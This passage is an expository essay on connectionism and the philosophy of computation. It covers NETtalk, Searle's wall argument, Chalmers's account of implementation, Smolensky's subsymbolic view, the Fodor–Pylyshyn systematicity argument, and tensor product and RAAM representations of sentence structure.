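Later networks resolved part of the dispute. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a network that reads a word one sound at a time, so it can handle words like *algalgal*. It got about 99% of unseen regular verbs right, and its only mistakes on irregular verbs were to add the regular ending, as in "throwed". It also had over 3,000 verbs to learn from, compared with the earlier network's 420. So Pinker and Prince were wrong if they thought no network could learn the past tense well.

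Whether networks learn to inflect words as people do is much less clear. *Are we there yet?* (2019) found insufficient evidence that the newer networks are good models of how people inflect words. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) tested small transformers on a Spanish pattern in which *pongo* ("I put") shares its irregular stem with all the subjunctive forms, such as *ponga*. Given invented verbs, Spanish speakers extended the irregular stem more readily to the "I" form than to the subjunctive, while the networks that had learned the pattern best did the reverse. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) could not say who had won the original debate.

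### NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network trained by backpropagation to convert letters into speech sounds, which a synthesiser could then play. NETtalk took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, making 203 in all. The network also had 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Counting a threshold for every unit, it had 18,629 adjustable numbers.

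NETtalk learned to read aloud from a transcript of 1,024 words of a child's speech. It first produced a kind of babble, then something like separate words, and after ten passes through the text its speech was understandable. After 50 passes it got 95% of the sounds right. It scored 78% on the next 439 words from the same child without further training, so it had done more than memorize the training words. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the thousand most common English words. It then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90% after five passes through that dictionary.

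Sejnowski and Rosenberg also examined the hidden units. A given letter strongly activated about a fifth of them. One unit responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities. When they trained three networks from different random starting weights, the final weights were completely different, yet in each network the patterns of hidden activity fell into two clear groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. The training did not specify this grouping, although the features used to code the target sounds already separated vowels from consonants.

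NETtalk learned only about spellings and sounds. It could pronounce "dog" without ever having encountered a dog. Sejnowski and Rosenberg point out that children, by contrast, learn to talk and know what many words mean before they learn to read.

### The advantages the Churchlands claimed

The Churchlands claimed that parallel networks tolerate damage, store information in a way that makes it quick to retrieve, and compute very fast.

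NETtalk supports the claim about damage. Its weights had an average size of about 0.8, and random changes of up to 0.5 in either direction hardly affected its performance. Larger changes made it worse only gradually, and it relearned faster than it had originally learned. This tolerance comes from spreading the computation over many units, so small networks can lack it. The exclusive-or network has six connections, and if it loses any one of them it gets at least one answer wrong.

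The Churchlands use the claim about storage to answer the problem of relevance. A network stores information in its weights, and the input activates the relevant part as it passes through them, so the network doesn't have to search a database. NETtalk finds the right pronunciation of a *c* from the surrounding letters in this way. Picking out which of a million facts about the world matters in a conversation is much harder, and the Churchlands had no network that could do it.

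In their boldest claim, the Churchlands write that "the computation time would be exactly the same" whether a layer had four units or a hundred million, and whether its weights computed one-digit sums or second-order differential equations. This is true if every unit and connection has its own hardware and the number of layers is fixed. All the units in a layer then work at once, and the signal takes the same time to pass through the network whatever the weights are.

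Most networks of the 1980s ran as programs on ordinary computers, which handle the connections one at a time. On a VAX minicomputer, a version of NETtalk with 10,000 weights processed about two letters per second during training, and Rumelhart and McClelland's model needed 260 hours of computer time to learn its verbs.

Even with ideal hardware, a harder function may need a bigger network. With no hidden units, NETtalk could not exceed 82% on the thousand common words, however long it trained. A function with *n* on/off inputs and one on/off output gives one of two answers for each of 2^*n* input patterns, so there are 2^(2^*n*) such functions. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that NETtalk's weights needed only about 4 bits of precision each. A network with *W* such weights has at most 2^(4*W*) possible settings, and each setting computes one function. To be able to compute every function,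 the network therefore needs at least 2^*n* ÷ 4 weights. For 50 inputs, this is about 280 trillion, nearly three times the number of connections that the Churchlands attribute to the human brain.

Adding layers can sometimes reduce the number of units a network needs, but each layer takes extra time. Networks with feedback have no fixed number of steps, and Copeland describes them as going through cycle after cycle of activity until they settle down. The Churchlands say that the brain is full of feedback connections, so their claim about computation time does not apply to the brain as a whole. They also concede that brains do very badly at tasks that require millions of repeated steps on a small input, and that conventional computers will always be needed for those tasks.

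The calculation covers all possible functions, though, and an animal that has to tell food from non-food needs only a few, which are probably much more orderly than most. English spelling, despite its oddities, is orderly enough that NETtalk reached 90% accuracy on the dictionary with a network that takes roughly 100,000 bits to describe, while the dictionary itself takes nearly two million.

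## What it means for a brain or a network to run a program

NETtalk learned to pronounce English on a VAX minicomputer, and the VAX was running a program. It is less clear whether the network itself was running one, or whether a brain does, because "runs a program" can mean at least three things.

Saying that a brain or a network runs a program can mean that it computes a function that some program could compute, however it gets from inputs to outputs. It can also mean that the system's internal states cause one another in the pattern that a particular algorithm specifies. Or it can mean that the system stores instructions and carries them out, as a desktop computer does when it loads a word processor.

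| | Computes a program's function | Has an algorithm's causal structure | Reads stored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained network | Yes | Yes, at least that of its own units and weights | No, though a computer simulating it does |
| Brain | Probably | Probably, but nobody knows most of the details | Only when a person deliberately follows rules |

In January 1990 Searle granted that brains run programs ("it does that, too"), though he thought this was trivial. The Churchlands also called the brain a kind of computer, but they didn't think this was trivial, because the functions it computes are very complex. They added that a brain can compute without anyone having programmed it and without being divided into hardware and software. So they accepted that the brain computes functions but denied that it works by reading stored instructions. Neither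 article explains what it takes for a physical system to follow one algorithm rather than another, and most of the later argument has been about that.

Searle calls the brain a computer because a computer can simulate it. This is a poor reason, since a computer can also simulate a hurricane, and a hurricane doesn't compute anything. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, points out that scientists mostly use computer models because they cannot solve their equations exactly. The difficulty of solving the equations doesn't show that the system they describe is computing.

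### Serial machines, parallel machines and universal networks

Searle is correct that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can, because the serial machine can simulate the parallel one. It keeps a list of every unit's activity, works out each unit's new activity in turn, and writes the results in a second list. When it has finished, it replaces the first list with the second.

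A serial machine needs the second list to get the same result as a parallel network. Suppose two units each copy the other's activity at every step, and the first is off while the second is on. In parallel, they swap states. A serial machine with only one list would turn the first unit on to match the second, then keep the second on to match the first's new state, leaving both on.

This recipe assumes that the units change in steps and that a finite number of digits can record their activity. Neurons vary continuously, so a digital computer could only approximate them. David Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993) that an approximation is enough. Brains are noisy, so their proper working can hardly depend on the tenth decimal place of some quantity. The simulation might not do exactly what a particular brain does on one occasion,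 but it would do something the brain might have done with slightly different noise.

Networks can also imitate programs, within limits. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts began this line of work in 1943. They treated neurons as logic gates because most neurons either fire or don't, as *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* explains.

For any function from on/off inputs to an on/off output, there is a network of threshold units that computes it. One such network has a hidden unit for each row of the function's truth table whose output is on. That unit has a weight of 1 from every input that is on in its row and −1 from every input that is off. If the row has *k* inputs on, the unit receives a total of *k* for that row and at most *k* − 1 for any other, so a threshold of *k* − 0.5 makes it respond only to its own row. The output unit turns on if any hidden unit does.

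A network can also approximate smooth functions. A hidden unit with a very large weight has an output curve that is almost a step. Subtracting a second step that begins slightly further along leaves a narrow bump, and adding many bumps of the right heights gives a close fit to any continuous curve over a limited range. In 1989, several researchers proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of any number of inputs as closely as one likes, as long as the inputs stay within fixed bounds.

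These results allow as many units as the function needs, and with 50 inputs the table method could require up to 10¹⁵. The theorem about smooth functions also allows weights of any precision. Neither result shows that training would find the right weights, so they don't establish the Churchlands' claim that there are procedures for adjusting a network until it computes almost any function one might want.

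A fixed network also cannot do everything that a Turing machine can. For example, a network of *n* on/off units that reads a row of *a*'s followed by a row of *b*'s, one letter at a time, cannot always tell whether there are equally many of each. The network has only 2^*n* possible states, so two different numbers of *a*'s must leave it in the same state. It will then give the same answer in both cases when the same *b*'s follow, even when only one of those answers is right. A Turing machine avoids this because its tape never runs out, and Piccinini notes that McCulloch and Pitts's networks become equivalent to Turing machines if they are given a tape.

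Mathematicians have also studied networks whose weights are exact real numbers, with infinitely many digits. Piccinini reports that, with the right weights, such networks could compute every function from strings of symbols to strings of symbols, including functions that no Turing machine can compute. But no physical device could store such a weight or protect it from noise. A desktop computer also has finite memory, so it is universal only in the same idealised sense as a network with a tape.

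But even an ideal computer cannot compute every function. Piccinini criticises the Churchlands for saying that a standard digital computer can compute "any rule-governed" function. One counterexample is the function that gives 1 if a program will eventually stop and 0 if it will run for ever. This function is well defined, but no program can compute it in every case. If one could, we could write a second program that applied the first to the second's own code, then ran for ever if the result was 1 and stopped if it was 0, which would make the result wrong.

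Piccinini also warns against inferring from Church's thesis that a computer could reproduce whatever the brain does, a mistake that Jack Copeland named the Church–Turing fallacy. The thesis is about procedures that a person can carry out by rote, and the brain's activity may not be one. Chalmers has a better reason for thinking that a program could compute what the brain does. The known laws of physics seem to be computable, and brains obey them. This is why the table includes the word "probably".

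### The same answers by different routes

Adding one hidden unit per row gives a new network for exclusive or. One hidden unit responds only when the first input is on and the second is off, and the other responds only to the reverse. The output unit turns on if either does. The earlier network had an OR unit and an AND unit and subtracted the AND unit's output from the OR unit's. The two networks give the same answer to every input, so no test of their behaviour could distinguish them.

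*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) gives a more extreme example. One machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. Both machines compute the same function, but only the second tests for primes.

Different procedures can compute the same function, and classical AI researchers used this fact to justify ignoring the brain. They reasoned that if intelligence is a matter of computing the right function, the brain's particular way of computing it is irrelevant. The Churchlands think that how a machine computes its function matters. This view requires a way of telling which procedure a machine is using, and Searle soon argued that there is no fact about which one it is using.

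### Searle's wall

On 30 March 1990, Searle gave his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association in Los Angeles. In January he had assumed that computers manipulate symbols and had denied only that this gives them thoughts with meaning. He now argued that something counts as a symbol only because an observer treats it as one. The Chinese room was meant to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, but he now claimed that syntax is also not intrinsic to physics, and said he should have seen this ten years earlier.

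Searle compares computers with carburettors. One can make a carburettor out of brass or steel, but not out of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. Yet defenders of the computer model of the mind readily accepted that trained pigeons could make up a computer. Searle concludes that something is a computer only because somebody can treat its states as 0s and 1s, and he argues that one can do this with anything. On this view, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same form as the program. A big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

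Searle's argument does not depend on the wall, the most famous part of the address. He thought that a stricter definition of computation, which required a program's states to cause one another, could probably exclude the wall. Even then, he argued, a physical state would count as a symbol only for somebody who used it as one, just as a rock shaped like a chair would not function as a chair until somebody used it that way. He concluded that "The brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, and so is not even false.

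If Searle is right, strong AI faces a more serious problem than it did in January 1990. Strong AI is the theory that anything running the right program has a mind, and it can be true only if there is a fact about which things are running that program.

Searle saw that his view has trouble with ordinary explanations. We say that pressing a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs, and this looks like a causal explanation. Searle answers that the explanation refers indirectly to the people who programmed the machine. But the difference between a machine running vi and one running emacs is in the machines and doesn't depend on how anyone describes them, since the same key would still have different effects on the two machines if everyone who knew about the editors died tonight.

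### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers's reply to Searle is also a reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published a more detailed argument of the same kind in 1988. Putnam takes an ordinary object, such as a rock, and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in the same total condition twice, so he labels its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes after noon "A", and those during the other three "B". Over those seven minutes the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine would.

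Chalmers objects that these labels only describe what actually happened. A system implements a machine only if some mapping from its physical states to the machine's states preserves every transition, including those that never occur. If the machine goes from A to B, the system must reliably move from any state labelled A to one labelled B, however it reached the first. Putnam's labelling of the rock fails this test because, if the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock would have entered a state he never labelled.

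Chalmers then finds a way around his own objection. Suppose an object contains a reliable clock, which goes through its states regardless of outside conditions, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. One can then label the object's states so that it implements any machine that has no inputs. Chalmers takes this to show that such machines are too simple to model a mind, since each state has only one possible successor.

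So consider a machine with an input, such as a lamp with a push-button. Pressing the button switches the lamp from off to on or from on to off, and otherwise it stays as it is. To give the wall a chance, let a tap on the wall count as pressing the button. Here is what happens in one run, with the wall's successive conditions called *w*₁ to *w*₅:

| Minute | Button and wall | Lamp at start of minute | Wall at start of minute | Label for the wall's condition |
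|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressed, tapped | Off | *w*₁ | "off" |
| 2 | Left alone | On | *w*₂ | "on" |
| 3 | Pressed, tapped | On | *w*₃ | "on" |
| 4 | Pressed, tapped | Off | *w*₄ | "off" |
| 5 | | On | *w*₅ | "on" |

The labels fit the run. But if nobody had touched the button or the wall in the first minute, the lamp would have stayed off. The wall would still have gone into *w*₂, which is labelled "on", if tapping makes no difference to it, or into some other condition that has no label if tapping does. The lamp follows four rules, one for each combination of state and input. The rule for an unlit lamp that nobody touches never came up in this run, and nothing about the wall corresponds to it.

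The wall would satisfy Chalmers's definition for the two-state machine, as he admits, if every tap left a permanent mark that also showed when it happened. Each possible history of taps would then leave the wall in a different condition (there are 16 histories after four minutes), so one could work out what the lamp would have done in each case and label each condition to match. For the same reason, the machine that always outputs zero would count as testing for primes if it also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

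Chalmers responds by considering the internal structure of each state. A word processor's state consists of the contents of many memory locations, and what happens in one depends on what is in others. Chalmers requires each of these parts to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions to affect one another as the program specifies, for every combination of values they could have. A machine with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would make all the right transitions at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

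That number applies to only one labelling, and Searle's observer can search for one that works, so the number is less decisive than it looks. Chalmers himself found imaginary systems that meet his definition merely by having every part record the previous state of all the parts. Such a system with three parts triples in size at every step, so after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times bigger. No real wall grows like this, but Chalmers concedes that his definition needs a further condition to rule such systems out.

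I think this refutes the claim that a wall runs a program, which Searle had already partly given up. It still allows everything to implement *some* computation. Chalmers agrees that a stomach does, but denies that this is what makes its activity digestion. The remaining disagreement is partly about words.

Searle accepts that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain that matches the pattern in a computer running the text editor vi, but he refuses to call this computation unless somebody interprets it. Chalmers thinks the matching causal pattern is all there is to computation.

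On Chalmers's account, an observer has some freedom in describing what a system computes. For example, an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high is an AND gate if high stands for 1, but an OR gate if low stands for 1, because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is. But both descriptions apply to the same causal structure, and no relabeling of the voltages would make the gate a word processor.

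A system can also implement several different computations at once, as a desktop computer does when it runs a clock and a text editor. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks this is a serious problem for the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, since one system might implement two automata that, on this view, are each enough for a different mind. Chalmers accepts this consequence and says we should then expect two minds.

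Other critics ask why transitions that never happen should matter to a mind. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the sequence of states that a program goes through on a particular run. Chalmers can accept this, since the labelled wall goes through such a sequence. Unused transitions plainly matter to how a lamp works, since its button would do nothing without them, but it is harder to say whether they matter to conscious experience. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could hardly change what the system experiences, but defers discussing it.

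### Finding the algorithm in a network

Chalmers's requirement suggests that one can test whether a network follows a particular algorithm by changing something inside the network and checking whether the result is what the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds on this idea, treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation that one can test by intervening.

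When both inputs are on, the output of each of the two exclusive-or networks is off. In the network that subtracts AND from OR, forcing the AND unit off turns the output on. In the network with one hidden unit per row, both hidden units are already off, so forcing either one off changes nothing. This difference shows that the networks compute the same function in different ways.

How much detail the algorithm includes also matters. The 2025 paper gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method of training networks by small corrections. One version of it, called Adam, specifies how the size of the corrections changes, and a particular piece of Python code for Adam has to specify still more, such as a starting rate. A computer running that code implements all three. Similarly, every trained network implements the procedure of multiplying activities by weights and adding them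 up, which is why the table's entry is "yes". Researchers have to discover for each network whether it also implements some shorter algorithm that a person would find informative.

### Computing without instructions

A network can follow an algorithm without containing a copy of it. Piccinini's *Connectionist Computation* (2007) lists three claims that cannot all be true: typical networks compute, computing requires executing a program, and networks do not execute programs. Some philosophers have concluded that networks don't compute, and others that networks do execute programs. Piccinini denies that computing requires executing a program.

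Desktop computers provide a good reason to agree with him. A processor's adding circuit produces the right voltages because of how its gates are connected, without reading instructions on how to add. If every computation required a program, executing that program would be another computation that required its own program, and so on without end.

*Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini 2007) defines a computing mechanism as one that has the function of producing output strings from input strings. "Function" here means what the mechanism is for, so a wall is not a computing mechanism. Piccinini's *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* sorts networks by this standard. Some compute in the classical way, including ordinary digital computers, which are very large networks of logic gates. Others compute in a non-classical way, presumably including NETtalk, which turned strings of letters into strings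 of sounds. Others do not compute at all, and he thinks brains may well be among these.

Piccinini later reached a different answer about the brain by using a broader notion of computation. He and Bahar argue that neural processes are computations in a generic sense, but are neither digital nor analogue. Digital computation needs strings of digits, and analogue computation needs continuous signals. Neurons mostly send trains of separate spikes, which are not continuous, but the rate of the spikes seems to be what matters, and it varies by degrees. More recently, Piccinini has also changed his general theory. *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out* describes how he and Neal Anderson have replaced the account based on mechanisms with one based on "robust" mappings between physical and computational states. The new account is still meant to keep most things from counting as computers.

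Chalmers reserves the word "computer" for something programmable, meaning that one can set it up to implement many different computations. A network whose weights one can change seems to meet this condition. But its weights differ from a stored program, because each weight just affects the signal passing through its connection, and no part of the network looks the weights up and interprets them. A VAX simulating the network does look up the weights, as data for a program that would work equally well with other weights.

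Chalmers says the brain is "arguably" a computer. Learning changes what it computes, though too indirectly to be much like programming. People can also memorise a set of rules and work through them step by step, as in long division, but he calls this ability fairly incidental.

Searle thinks that really running a program requires knowing the rules and trying to follow them. Somebody doing long division does this, and it explains what they write down. He says a computer doing the same sum is not literally following rules and only behaves as if it were. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Searle's next book in The New York Review of Books in 1993, illustrated the contrast with a clerk who does division by rote without knowing that the marks stand for numbers. The clerk at least knows that there are rules to follow, while the machine only operates by the laws of physics. By this standard, even the desktop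 computer in the table would get a "no" for reading its instructions. The standard is too strict to explain why replacing the instructions changes what the machine does.

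## Symbols, subsymbols and the structure of thought

Searle's argument is about symbols, but he uses the word loosely. The slips in the man's baskets count as symbols because he can use the rules to identify them by shape, whether or not they mean anything to anyone in the room. Chalmers explains in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992) that classical AI had a stricter definition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, required a symbol to be atomic and to designate something. In the programming language LISP, for instance, CLYDE might stand for a particular elephant and ELEPHANT for elephants in general. A program can combine these atoms into a longer expression, such as a description of Clyde's circus, but cannot break the atoms into smaller pieces.

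A computational token, the smallest item that a computation operates on, does not have to designate anything. In the circus program, the tokens are also the items that carry meaning. The tokens in a network are the activities of units and the weights between them, and a single activity or weight need not stand for anything we have a word for.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, published in 1976, is that a physical system that manipulates symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Searle could accept that symbols are sufficient for intelligent action, since he lets the Chinese room give intelligent answers. Connectionists had more reason to doubt that symbols are necessary.

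### Smolensky's two levels

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gave the fullest statement of a connectionist alternative. Smolensky starts by distinguishing following rules from having a skill. A novice who solves a physics problem with a textbook works through explicit instructions one at a time, as Searle's man with the rule book does, and an ordinary program is a good model of this. Perceiving a room or speaking one's own language does not feel like following instructions, but classical AI assumed that it was the same kind of process, carried out unconsciously on symbols that stand for the concepts people use when they think about the task.

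Smolensky replaces this assumption with three hypotheses about intuitive thought:

- The state of the system at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and these numbers change according to an equation that contains the weights.
- Concepts have distributed representations, as patterns over many units.
- A complete, formal and precise description of the system is generally feasible only at the level of the units, which he calls the subconceptual level. Descriptions at the conceptual level, in terms of things like words and cups, are incomplete, informal or approximate.

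The past-tense model illustrates the last of these. At the conceptual level, its task is to turn "go" into "went" and "walk" into "walked". Its units stand for much finer features, such as a rounded sound between a front sound and a back one. It is roughly true that the model usually adds "-ed", but nobody could have predicted "membled" from that description. Predicting the output for a particular verb requires doing the arithmetic on the units. Smolensky compares this to the way the mechanics of molecules explains the laws of thermodynamics.

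Smolensky accepts that serial machines and networks can simulate each other, but thinks this is irrelevant. When a VAX simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activities and weights, not verbs or coffee, so the simulation is not a classical model of how people think about verbs or coffee. One can also build a network that carries out a classical program, but then the program is a complete description of the network at the conceptual level. If every successful network turned out to be like this, he wrote, it would be "a genuine defeat" for the research he was describing.

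He set out to formulate this position rather than prove it, and thought a serious test was at least a decade away. Even McCarthy, who had good reason to defend symbols, thought the idea of a level between symbols and neurons was plausible enough to be worth exploring. In a draft commentary, *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), he wrote that it was even more worthwhile to explore the conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient where intuition is important.

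### Coffee with and without the cup

If a concept is a pattern, there should be a pattern for coffee. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested a way to find it during a debate in 1984: take the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee. Smolensky works through this with some rough features, which he admits are not as fine-grained as they should be. He says that starting from a can, a tree or a man would give a different result, and it is easy to fill in the case of a can of ground coffee:

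| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without | Remainder | Can with coffee | Can without | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
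| Brown grains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Metal cylinder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both remainders represent coffee, but they share only the burnt smell. The system represents coffee with a family of overlapping patterns, none of which is always present. The division into coffee and cup is also rough, since "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the two together.

In a classical system, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, and its context consists of the surrounding symbols. On Smolensky's account, context changes the symbol's internal structure, so different patterns represent coffee in different contexts. The system has to rely on the overlap between these patterns to apply its information about coffee in each case, whereas a classical system relies on the symbol being identical.

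### The systematicity argument

Pylyshyn did not think this was good enough. In the same year, he and the philosopher Jerry Fodor published the best-known attack on connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They thought networks lacked structure. Fine-grained features alone did not impress them, because classical theories of speech and vision had used such features for years. They did not object to parallel computing, which a classical system can also do.

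In a classical system, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A". A single rule can therefore cover every case by writing "P" whenever "P and Q" appears, whatever P and Q are about and however long they are. A simple network might instead have a unit for "A and B" connected so that it turns on a unit for "A". It draws the same inference, but neither unit is part of the other. The label "A and B" has parts, but it is only there for the reader, and the network would behave the same without it. To infer C from "C and D", the network needs another connection.

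A set of active units cannot always show which parts of a thought belong together. Suppose that "John loves Mary" turns on units for John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. "Mary loves John" turns on a different set, so the network can tell the two apart. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" turns on the same six units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". One could add special units for things like John-as-lover-of-Mary, but the network would soon need about as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote an estimate that the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences in English is of the same order as the number of seconds in the history of the universe, around 4 × 10¹⁷.

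Their main argument needs only short sentences. It has five premises:

- Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
- This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
- Classical structure explains it. The two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can form one can form the other.
- A network without such parts does not explain it, because somebody could wire the network to represent one thought and not the other.
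- A network that has such parts, and processes that respond to them, is just a classical system made of units.

It follows that connectionism either fails to explain a basic fact about thought or describes the hardware on which a classical mind runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn relied mostly on language to argue that thought is systematic. Someone who learns English from a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, native speakers' thoughts must be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also "prepared to bet" that the same is true of most animals, so that if you can train one to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can train it to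 choose the picture in which the triangle is larger.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also had an older argument, that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, but connectionists could reject the "in principle". Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that people can hardly understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The reply was that everyone understands "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". It is much harder to deny that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John".

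The argument also raises a problem for the coffee example. Understanding one sentence about John and Mary helps with the other only if "John" means much the same thing in both. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" usually mean does not help with the idiom "the man kicked the bucket". If the pattern for John changed from one sentence to the next as much as the pattern for coffee does between the cup and the can, systematicity would be surprising.

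*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They discuss a network with one unit for each concept and then say that nothing important changes if each concept is a pattern over many units. If that were true, no network could represent structured thoughts, including the networks that everybody agrees can implement a classical machine. They also observe that a representation spread over many units *can* still lack parts with meanings of their own, but they need to show that it *must*.

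They could reply that their last premise explicitly makes an exception for implementations. But then their whole argument depends on that premise, which they support mainly by saying that no other explanation is available. The obvious way to answer them was to build a network that handles structure without working like a classical system.

### Binding names to roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out the mathematics of one such answer. He treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover, Mary the role of loved one and "loves" the role of verb. Each filler and each role has its own vector. A filler is bound to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The resulting grid of numbers is called their tensor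 product. Adding the grids gives the representation of the whole sentence.

Here is a small example. Let the fillers be

John = (1, 2), loves = (2, 5), Mary = (3, 1),

and let the roles be

lover = (1, 1, 0), loved one = (1, −1, 0), verb = (0, 0, 1).

Simply adding the fillers would give (6, 8) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so nothing would distinguish them. With roles, each sentence is a grid of two rows and three columns, which six units can hold:

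| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Mary as loved one | 3, −3, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| "loves" as verb | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 5 |
| **John loves Mary** (sum) | 4, −2, 2 | 3, 1, 5 |
| **Mary loves John** (sum) | 4, 2, 2 | 3, −1, 5 |

The names are now mixed together. The 4 in the corner is 1 from John plus 3 from Mary, and no unit or group of units belongs to John alone. We can still recover the lover by multiplying each row by the lover vector, number by number, adding the results, and dividing by 2 (the sum of the squares of the numbers in the lover vector). For "John loves Mary", the top row gives (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same procedure with the loved-one vector gives (3, 1), which is Mary. The role vectors here are at right angles, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but exact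 recovery is possible whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

This representation is systematic. Any name that can fill one role can fill the other, because the same procedure binds names to both. John's contribution varies with his role, as coffee's did with its container, but according to a rule.

In this example, changing the signs in the middle column is enough to turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". This works for every pair of names, because the first column is the sum of the two names and the middle column is their difference. A network could do it with one connection for each of the six units, using a weight of −1 for the two in the middle column and 1 for the other four. It would respond correctly to the structure of the sentence without determining who loves whom.

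The representation grows with each level of embedding. To represent "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", the network uses the whole six-number grid as a filler, and binding it to a role with three numbers takes 18 units. Another level of embedding takes 54 units. Smolensky shows that a network of fixed size can still hold larger structures, but it recovers their parts less and less accurately.

He presented tensor products as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) later found that tensor products closely approximate representations that large language models learn without anyone designing them.

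### Compressed sentences

Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, also published in 1990, learns its own codes. Chalmers used a version with 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. The input is three items of 13 numbers each, and training adjusts the weights until the output reproduces the input. All the information must pass through the 13 hidden units, so their activities become a compressed code for the three items. This code is the same size as a single item, so it can serve as an input item in a larger structure.

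"John loves Michael" takes one round of compression. "Michael is loved by John" takes three: one for "is loved", one for "by John", and one that combines the two resulting codes with "Michael". Each sentence ends up as 13 numbers.

Chalmers used five choices for each of the subject, verb and object, which gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He trained the RAAM on all 250. He then trained a separate network to turn the code of an active sentence directly into the code of the matching passive one, using 75 randomly chosen pairs. When he tested it on the other 50 active sentences, the RAAM decoded all 50 results as the correct passive sentences. A network trained in the opposite direction, from passive to active, also made no errors.

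A network that had only memorised 75 pairs would have failed on the new ones, so this one had learned something about sentence structure. It also never broke a sentence into words, reordered them and recombined them, as a classical program would have done. Chalmers concludes that it was not implementing a classical procedure.

The test was easy, though. Each name was the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random sample of 75 would include about 15 of them. The network therefore almost certainly never had to handle a familiar name in a new position. The RAAM had also seen the test sentences. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers found only limited generalisation when he trained the RAAM on a sample of the sentences. The paper attributes this to the way he represented the words, and reports 100% generalisation on his original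 sentences with a different representation.

Chalmers showed that such a network can exist, which was his aim. He did not offer it as a model of how people learn, since people can master the passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

### Whether systematicity has to be a law

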